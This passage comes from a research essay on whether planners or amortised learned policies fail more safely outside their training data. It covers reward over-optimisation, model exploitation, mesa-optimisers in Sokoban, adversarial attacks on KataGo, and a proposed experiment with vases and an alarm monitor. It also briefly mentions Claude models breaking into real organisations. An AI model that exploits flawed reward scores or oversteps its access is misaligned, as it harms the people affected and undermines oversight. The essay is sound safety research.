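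Extra computation makes a planner dangerous mainly if it lets the planner find more plans whose scores are unreliable. A chess engine with the exact rules can search indefinitely without this problem, at least along lines that it follows to the end of the game.

### Training against the same faulty score

An amortised system can end up with the same problem. Suppose a developer has a reward model that scores a language model's answers. The developer can have the model write 100 answers to each question and show the user the one with the highest score, which is a small search at decision time. The developer can also use the scores to train the language model, so that its first answer already scores well. The trained model doesn't compare any answers when it responds, but training has chosen its weights to be

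$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\hat{S}(s, f_\phi(s))\big].$$

If the network is flexible enough to give the best-scoring answer in every training situation, then in those situations $f_{\phi^*}(s)$ equals $a^*(s)$, the answer a perfect planner would find. The search now happens during training, and the weights contain the mistakes it found.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They recorded 40,000 episodes, trained a network on them to predict the effect of each action, and used reinforcement learning to train policies inside this learned model. The policies were networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units. Larger policies did better in the learned model, but performance in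 the actual game fell once the policy had more than about 250 units.

They also prove a bound that explains the pattern. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of a policy in the real environment and $\hat{V}(\pi)$ its value in the learned model. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy of all and $\hat{\pi}$ is the one in some set $\Pi$ that looks best in the model, then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \Big(V(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)\Big) + 2 \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \big|V(\pi) - \hat{V}(\pi)\big|.$$

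Adding policies to $\Pi$ can only reduce the first term, since the set may now include a better policy, and can only increase the second, since it may also include one that the model badly misjudges. An intermediate amount of freedom therefore tends to work best. In small random problems, Arumugam and colleagues got similar results by making the planner discount future rewards more heavily or by having it plan with partly random actions. Milder restrictions worked best when the model was fitted to more data.

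The bound is the same whether the system finds $\hat{\pi}$ by searching at decision time or by training beforehand. This suggests that the source of an amortised system's training signal may matter more than the fact that it is amortised. A network that imitates human chess players has no particular tendency to find moves that some score overrates. A network trained to maximise that score does, and a network that imitates a planner can inherit the planner's mistakes. (Leela's training corrects many such mistakes, because its value head learns from the actual results of games.)

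Amortised systems still have some advantages. Training can exploit the score only in situations that training covers, and developers can test the finished policy before releasing it. A planner starts a new search in every unfamiliar situation, including those where its score is least reliable.

### What scaling laws leave out

Advocates of amortised systems also hope to use scaling laws to predict how a system will behave before it is deployed, even outside its training distribution. These laws describe how the loss of generative models falls smoothly as the models get larger and train on more data.

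The usual scaling laws don't support this. They describe the average loss on inputs from the training distribution,

$$L(\phi) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell_\phi(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the input $s$ and $\ell_\phi(s)$ the loss on it. If $p(s)$ is zero, the network can do anything at all on that input without changing the curve. Rare inputs hardly matter either. If one input in a million is of some unusual kind, raising the loss on those inputs by 100 raises the average by only 0.0001.

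Researchers can directly measure the loss on an unfamiliar dataset and fit a curve to it. Larger models will probably do better on many such datasets. But nobody can list every way the world might differ from the training data, and in Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, progress on one unfamiliar dataset did not reliably mean progress on another.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to doubt that more computation makes dangerous outputs rarer. The agent produces its own data, and developers tend to spend extra computation on gathering more experience instead of fitting a fixed dataset more closely. An agent that explores widely enough will eventually try the high-scoring plans that a planner would have found, and training will then reinforce them. Removing the dangerous plans from its experience could be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

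### Familiar actions with new consequences

An agent can stay close to its past behaviour and still do harm. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A network trained on ordinary games would keep attacking the opponent's king, and the better it was at ordinary chess, the sooner it would lose. Someone could fix a planner by changing one line of its scoring function, while the network would need retraining. But if nobody changed the scoring function, the planner would fail in the same way.

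Staying close to past behaviour limits harm only if that behaviour was harmless to begin with and stays harmless in the new setting, and an amortised system guarantees neither. The scheduler that went on booking restaurants during the pandemic shows how a default behaviour can become harmful in a new setting, as does a balancing robot whose motor falls back to doing nothing. The Claude models that broke into real organisations were also using skills that their exercises called for.

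### Planning inside a learned policy

The argument also assumes that the learned mapping does not itself contain a planner. One reason to expect this is that many networks have a fixed number of layers, with no obvious way to loop or to follow branches as a tree search does. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) nevertheless constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a graph, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. Gradient-based training can find this solution if the training data contain suitable worked examples. An agent can also search by interacting with its environment. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer agent can learn to do this when it gets a reward only at the end of a task.

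Some of the best evidence from trained agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in world model. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each action. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence its actions.

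Linear classifiers, known as probes, were trained on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before moving made its plans more accurate.

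To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the network's activity so that the plan followed the long route. In levels where the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In levels where the routes were for a box, the agent moved the box along the long one in 56 to 81% of cases. Random directions of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases.

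*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly works out the algorithm in a closely related network. Some of the network's channels store future moves, and the weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. These weights amount to part of a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase it, so another route can take over. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that store routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

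The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. This is a single level, solved with help, but it suggests that an internal planner can be useful far outside its training conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its internal preferences also differed slightly from the reward. Each step slightly reduced the agent's reward, but the network's scores for routes did not depend on their length. It usually took short routes only because they connected to a target sooner.

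### Look-ahead that loses to habit

Leela's policy network also looks ahead, at least in some positions. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. They then replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered board. When they did this on the square where the third move of the solution would land (counting both players' moves), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that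 the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this depends strongly on the position.

The network sometimes computes the correct move but plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would have played if its computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the network's own value head estimated better winning chances after the correct move than after the move it played. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered its activity away from its tendency toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

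This partly supports the case for amortised systems, since habits learned from millions of games pulled the network towards cautious moves when its look-ahead had found sharper ones. But that caution made it miss forced checkmates, and in another system a harmful habit could override a sensible plan. The result also makes behaviour harder to predict, because even someone who had found the look-ahead algorithm inside the network would have predicted the wrong move in these puzzles.

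### Does training favour inner search?

These examples show that inner planning can arise, but not how common it is. One argument for expecting it is that a search can be written as a short program. A network could store a goal and a general method for finding answers, instead of the right answer for every situation. If training favours simple solutions, it might favour this one.

The essay *inner search processes are not compute efficient* objects that gradient descent doesn't select for short programs. It adjusts the weights of a fixed-size computation, with perhaps 50 serial steps and limited memory. Every candidate the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct answer. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics. It defines search narrowly, as evaluating several candidates and returning the best,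 so a network could still pursue a goal by other means, as a thermostat does. John Wentworth replied that search has a recursive structure and that some heuristics work on many kinds of problems, both of which might make inner search more likely.

The essay makes an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Sokoban levels seem close to this, and Jenner and colleagues selected their chess puzzles to be hard to solve by heuristics, so the experiments are compatible with the essay. Whether the exception covers most of the work of a large language model is less clear, and such a model can also search in the text it writes.

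### What a general agent must have learned

Several theorems establish what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, however it works inside. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes nearly the best decision under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what influences what and how strongly. For example, to keep making good decisions without retraining, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to some sequences of decisions that do.

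Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate $P$ with an error of at most

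$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the bound for 51 sub-goals rises only to 0.14.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a stiff door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. Before making 100 pushes, the agent has to commit either to the door opening at most $k$ times or to it opening more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so we can roughly estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which its choice switches. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But they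 also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without its policy containing any information about these probabilities.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, or 200 bits for 100 states and four actions.

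These results imply that an amortised system that keeps performing well under many kinds of change, or across many long goals, must contain much of the knowledge that a planner would use. But they don't establish how the system uses that knowledge. For example, an enormous table that listed a good action for every state and every goal would satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and someone could extract a world model from it, but looking up an entry involves no search. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

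## Experiments comparing planners with learned policies under shift

Several research groups have tested whether planners or learned policies cope better outside their training data, though mostly by counting completed tasks.

### Two rooms and a door

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared one planner with five learned policies in a small simulated world. A dot moves around a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms that share one door, and it has 200 steps to reach a random target in the other room. All six methods learned from about 3 million recorded steps of the dot's movements, without any rewards.

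The planner, called PLDM, learned an encoder $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor $f$, which estimates how an action changes that list. Given a picture of the goal, $s_g$, it looks for the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ with the lowest cost

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert h(s_g) - f(\hat{z}_t, a_t) \big\rVert,$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps. It samples many sequences, concentrates on those with low costs, takes the first action of the result and then plans again.

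Of the five policies, GCBC imitates the recorded movements towards a given goal, and CRL, GCIQL and HIQL use reinforcement learning to reach given goals. HILP learns a kind of map on which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction on that map. The table shows how often each method reached the target, first with good recordings and then with recordings that always stayed in one room.

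| Method | Good recordings | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good recordings, the planner was the worst of the six. When the recordings included no trips through the door, it did better than four of the policies, though its lead over HIQL is within the variation between training runs. Sobal and colleagues suggest that those four policies failed because they train on pairs of a state and a goal from the same recording, so they never train on reaching a goal in the other room. The planner only has to predict what each step does. But HILP is also a learned policy, and it reached the target every time, which suggests that what a policy learns matters at least as much as whether the system plans.

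The other tests in the two rooms gave similar results. HILP and the planner performed best when the data came from random movements and when each recording was only 16 steps long, although the longest trips take about 90 steps. With a few thousand steps of data, the planner reached the target almost half the time, more often than any of the policies.

### Unseen mazes

The planner's clearest advantage was in new mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained agents on random movements recorded in 5 to 40 small mazes, then tested them in mazes with other layouts. When they trained and tested in one fixed maze, every method succeeded in at least 97% of runs. In the new mazes, only the planner remained reliable, even after training on just five layouts. The policies did worse as the layouts differed more from those in training.

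A new maze rearranges familiar parts. A world model has something easier to learn than a policy does, because pushing against a wall has the same effect everywhere, while the right direction to move depends on the whole layout. The planner's predictor in this test was also a small convolutional network, which mostly uses the area around each point, so some of the planner's advantage may come from the architecture rather than from planning.

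Planning was expensive. A 200-step episode in the two rooms took 13.44 seconds with the planner and 0.12 seconds with an ordinary policy.

In a final test, the dot had to avoid a pursuer. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the planner's cost, so that it maximised its predicted distance from the pursuer without retraining. The planner escaped more often than HILP did with its direction reversed. The other policies can only approach goals, so they were not tested. This flexibility would be dangerous if someone got the sign wrong, since the planner would avoid the intended goal just as skilfully. None of these tests gave the agents a wrong goal or anything they could damage.

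### Searching for a way back

A robot that imitates demonstrations can drift into states that the demonstrations never covered, where its mistakes compound. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, address this problem with search. Their system, SAILOR, starts with the next eight movements proposed by a diffusion policy. It samples possible corrections, predicts their results with a world model, and scores each predicted state by how much it resembles part of an expert's run. The robot carries out the first step of the best corrected plan, then repeats the process.

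On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR succeeded more often than diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. Those policies still succeeded less often when given five to ten times as many demonstrations, and their performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations.

SAILOR was also trained through interaction with the environment and the diffusion policies were not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between planning and amortisation. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained in the environment by reinforcement learning with a learned reward, which still did worse than SAILOR with five times as much interaction. SAILOR is also partly amortised, because its base policy is regularly trained to imitate the corrections that the search finds. This training improved its results.

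Jain and colleagues also tested for model exploitation. They increased the number of sampled corrections from 256, the number used in training, to 2,048, and performance did not fall. This is encouraging, but the system has several protections against exploitation. The corrections start from the policy's proposed plan, so few of them are very unfamiliar. The reward model keeps training on states that the search has reached, and the planner lowers a plan's score when its five value networks disagree. A search without these protections might well have done worse with more samples.

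### World models that fail when colours change

The planner from the maze experiments did much worse when objects looked different. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested it and two other planners on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They changed one property of the scene at a time.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
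| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

(In the paper's main comparison, without any changes, the three planners scored 94%, 78% and 92%, so the success rates in the two tests aren't directly comparable.)

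PLDM generalized to new mazes but not to a new background colour. A new maze only rearranges familiar walls, but a new colour is an unfamiliar feature that may cause the encoder to misrepresent the whole scene. Planning can't correct such an error, because every candidate plan starts from the same wrong representation. The planners also normally executed all 25 steps of a plan before taking a new observation, so they had little chance to detect errors.

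These results don't show that a policy would have done better. Maes and colleagues tested GCBC, which scored 75% on the ordinary task, but didn't report its performance in the altered scenes. A policy network has to interpret the same pictures, so it may be just as sensitive to colour.

Another planner, TD-MPC2, did badly even without a change of scene. Trained on fixed recordings, it succeeded in only 12% of runs on Push-T and 4% on a task with a cube. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings and that its predictor was wrong about those actions, which would be model exploitation.

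The predictor's errors were larger on average in unfamiliar settings, but they were of little use for predicting failure because the errors in successful and failed runs largely overlapped. This makes it less likely that an observer could detect a failing planner by comparing its predictions with what happens.

A planner can, however, use those errors to update its world model while it works. In *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026), the researchers compared two ways of doing this after each action. The simpler one reduces the prediction error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ on recent steps. The other minimises

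$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted cost of the plans that the planner is considering, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The second term makes the model more optimistic that those plans will reach the goal. A planner only sees the results of actions it takes, so it can stay wrong about better actions indefinitely. Optimism gives it a reason to try them.

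When Mete and colleagues updated only the predictor, the simpler method raised success under shift by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and the optimistic one by 13.5. In a two-room task with corrupted images, both methods did worse than the planner would have done with its original model. The researchers measured only success. Trying a plan based on an optimistic prediction is reasonable when failure wastes only a few steps, but it could be disastrous near a cliff.

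### Penalties for uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Planners can also be made more pessimistic. A common method lowers the score of a plan when the world model is uncertain about its results. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), this did not prevent accidents. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, using distance sensors. Its planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest value of

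$$d_{\text{goal}} + \lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the predicted final distance to the goal, $R$ estimates the risk and $\lambda$ sets how much risk counts. The table shows how often the robot collided with something, for four ways of estimating risk.

| Risk estimate | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
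| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so the rise from 26% to 34% could be partly chance, but the uncertainty penalty clearly didn't help. The model's uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.11) with the robot's closeness to obstacles. An obstacle the robot has already seen moves fairly predictably, so the model's uncertainty can be quite low near it. Uncertainty was often higher in open space, so the penalty pushed the robot towards predictable places, some of which were dangerous. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent can't see everything and danger begins at a sharp boundary.

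The result seems to conflict with that of Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*. They trained a second network to reproduce the states in the world model's training data. This network reproduces unfamiliar states badly, so they had the planner penalize each predicted state in proportion to the network's error. The planner then came closer to the desired arrangement of grains, rope and cloth. For cloth, the average distance fell from 9.2 to 5.4. However, they tested only five scenes per material and reported results for the penalty weight that worked best on each material. For grains, half the best weight gave worse results than no penalty.

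The two findings are compatible if the failures have different causes. Keeping a planner near its training data helps when plans fail because the world model is wrong about unfamiliar states. It helps much less when the danger, such as an obstacle, appeared often in training, because staying near familiar states does not keep the planner away from it.

Wang also compared four world models of different accuracy, and better predictions made little difference to either planners or learned policies. The best model had half the prediction error of the worst, yet planners using either collected about the same reward. When Wang used the models to train policies instead, the policies' average rewards were within 0.4 points of each other across all four models.

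The results for one planner point the other way. The planner that used an ensemble of three models collided in 38% of episodes, compared with 12 to 18% for the other three planners, and its average reward was at least about two points lower. This reward gap apparently disappeared with trained policies. Search may have exploited the models' errors in a way that the trained policies did not, but Wang doesn't discuss this and reports no collision rates for the policies.

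### Go programs with and without search

Programs that play the board game Go allow a closer comparison, because the same network can play with or without search. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, has a policy head and a value head, like the chess engine Leela. It can play the policy head's choice directly, or it can search possible continuations and use the value head to judge the resulting positions. Here too, the policy head is an amortised version of the search.

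Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. It otherwise plays so weakly that it loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

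| Positions searched per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions for a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of the games at that setting.

Another attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the ordinary version of the attack won only 15%, although a much slower version that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88%. Search probably helps more against this attack than against the ring capture because the loss comes sooner. A pass can end the game at once, so even a short search can find the loss. Capturing a ring may be many moves away,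 and until the search gets that far, it relies on the value head, which misjudges such positions.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, so search does not always make a flawed evaluator more dangerous. But KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so only its evaluation of positions can be wrong. A robot that plans with a learned world model can also be wrong about what its actions do. In addition, an opponent found KataGo's flaw by looking for it, whereas in model exploitation the planner's own search finds the error.

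Later versions of KataGo were trained on positions from the attack, but this helped only partly. A new version of the ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a different attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 positions per move but was less effective against deep searches. Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness either, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original ring attack also works on a program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

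### Choosing answers or training on the same scores

Language models provide another comparison with a shared evaluator, because the same reward model can guide either best-of-$n$ selection, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, or reinforcement learning. To compare the two fairly, researchers measure how far each moves the model's answers from what it would originally have written, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$. For best-of-$n$ selection, it is at most

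$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up the standard experiment in 2022. They used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As optimisation against a small model continues, the large model's scores at first rise in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, then stall or fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this with a true judge of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They compared best-of-$n$ selection with "policy tilting", which raises the probability of each answer according to its score. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on $K$ would ideally reach the same result as policy tilting. One formula fitted both methods with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%.

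They also prove a limit in a simplified model, where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and each answer suits one prompt in a thousand. Then $\ln(1 + 2pM)$ is about 6.4, so no system can gain more than about $3.6\sigma$. Choosing among more than about 1,600 answers can't raise this limit. The theorem applies to any way of choosing answers, so the limit is the same for searching at decision time and training beforehand.

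Some evidence favours search. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work in which best-of-$n$ selection often outperformed reinforcement learning at the same divergence. It also cites a proof that a large $n$ leads to over-optimisation if the reward model has a fixed error.

These comparisons are about how strongly a system optimises, not how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Only best-of-$n$ selection uses the reward model again on such prompts. The results still support the view that where the scores come from matters more than when the system uses them.

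### Which kinds of graceful failure did they measure?

A system can fail gracefully by losing performance slowly, doing little harm, failing predictably or giving a warning. The experiments mostly measured the loss of performance.

| Experiment | Decline in performance | Harm | Predictability | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen mazes | Planner declined least | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
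| SAILOR | Planner recovered more often, but had extra practice | Not measured | Not measured | The learned reward distinguished failing runs from successful ones |
| Push-T with altered scenes | Planners declined sharply; no policy for comparison | Not measured | Not measured | Prediction error was a poor guide |
| Updating the world model | Planners usually recovered some performance | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
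| Robot among obstacles | No shift in the main tests | Collisions, for planners only | Not measured | Uncertainty was a poor guide |
| Novelty penalty | Planner got closer to its goal | Not measured | Not measured | Unfamiliarity helped to avoid bad plans |
| Attacks on KataGo | Search reduced losses without preventing them | Only lost games | People learned to repeat the attack | KataGo was confident until almost the end |
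| Best-of-$n$ and policy tilting | Similar at equal divergence | Only lower-quality answers | One formula fitted both | Not measured |

On the available evidence, planning often helps agents complete tasks when familiar parts appear in new combinations, but that does not make it safer. Suppose a planner and a policy both have a wrong goal and break something valuable whenever they reach it. If the planner reaches it in 90% of new mazes and the policy in 40%, the planner does more than twice as much damage. It would also be more than twice as useful if the goal were right. A fair test has to separate harm caused by searching from harm caused by competence.

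### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these experiments gives a planner and a policy the same wrong goal, changes their surroundings and measures the damage. The mouse in the maze would be a good starting point. Researchers could train a reward estimator on mazes where the cheese is always in the upper right corner, check that it gives high scores for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and then freeze it. They could then compare four agents:

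- a planner that searches in a learned world model for the plan with the highest estimated reward;
- a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same world model to maximise the same estimates;
- a policy that imitates the planner's choices in the training mazes;
- a policy that imitates recorded trips to the cheese and never uses the estimator.

The first three agents rely on the same mistaken scores, so any difference in how they behave in new mazes comes from how they use those scores. The last agent learns from examples instead, to test whether this is safer than learning from a score.

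To measure harm, the test mazes need to contain something an agent can damage, such as vases on the shortest route to the corner. The world model's training data should include broken vases, so that the planner can predict the result of walking through one, but the reward estimator should have learned nothing about them. Walking through a vase is then the kind of new, high-scoring plan that critics of planners worry about. The researchers would count the broken vases but not use the count to train any agent.

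The changes should vary in size, from one moved wall or a slightly different colour to an entirely new maze, and some mazes should have no cheese. Before testing, the researchers would adjust the amount of search until the planner and the reward-trained policy did equally well in the training mazes. Afterwards, they would compare how many vases were broken by agents that navigated the new mazes about equally well. Each agent would need many copies with different random seeds, since what a network learns can depend on chance.

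The experiments could also measure how well people predict each agent's behavior in very different mazes after watching it in slightly altered ones. They could test how often a monitor raises an alarm before the first vase breaks, with the false-alarm rate held equal across agents.

If amortisation itself limits harm, both the reward-trained policy and the one that imitates the planner should break fewer vases than the planner at equal skill, and the planner should break more as it searches longer. If the training signal matters more, the reward-trained policy should break about as many vases as the planner once its training mazes contain vases that the estimator ignores. Only the policy trained on recorded trips would then keep avoiding vases, provided the recorded mice walked around them.

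Repeating the test with an exact simulator in place of the learned world model would distinguish failures caused by wrong predictions from those caused by the wrong goal. Perfect predictions should prevent accidents that come from misjudging what an action does, but they would also help a planner with the wrong goal reach the wrong corner more reliably.
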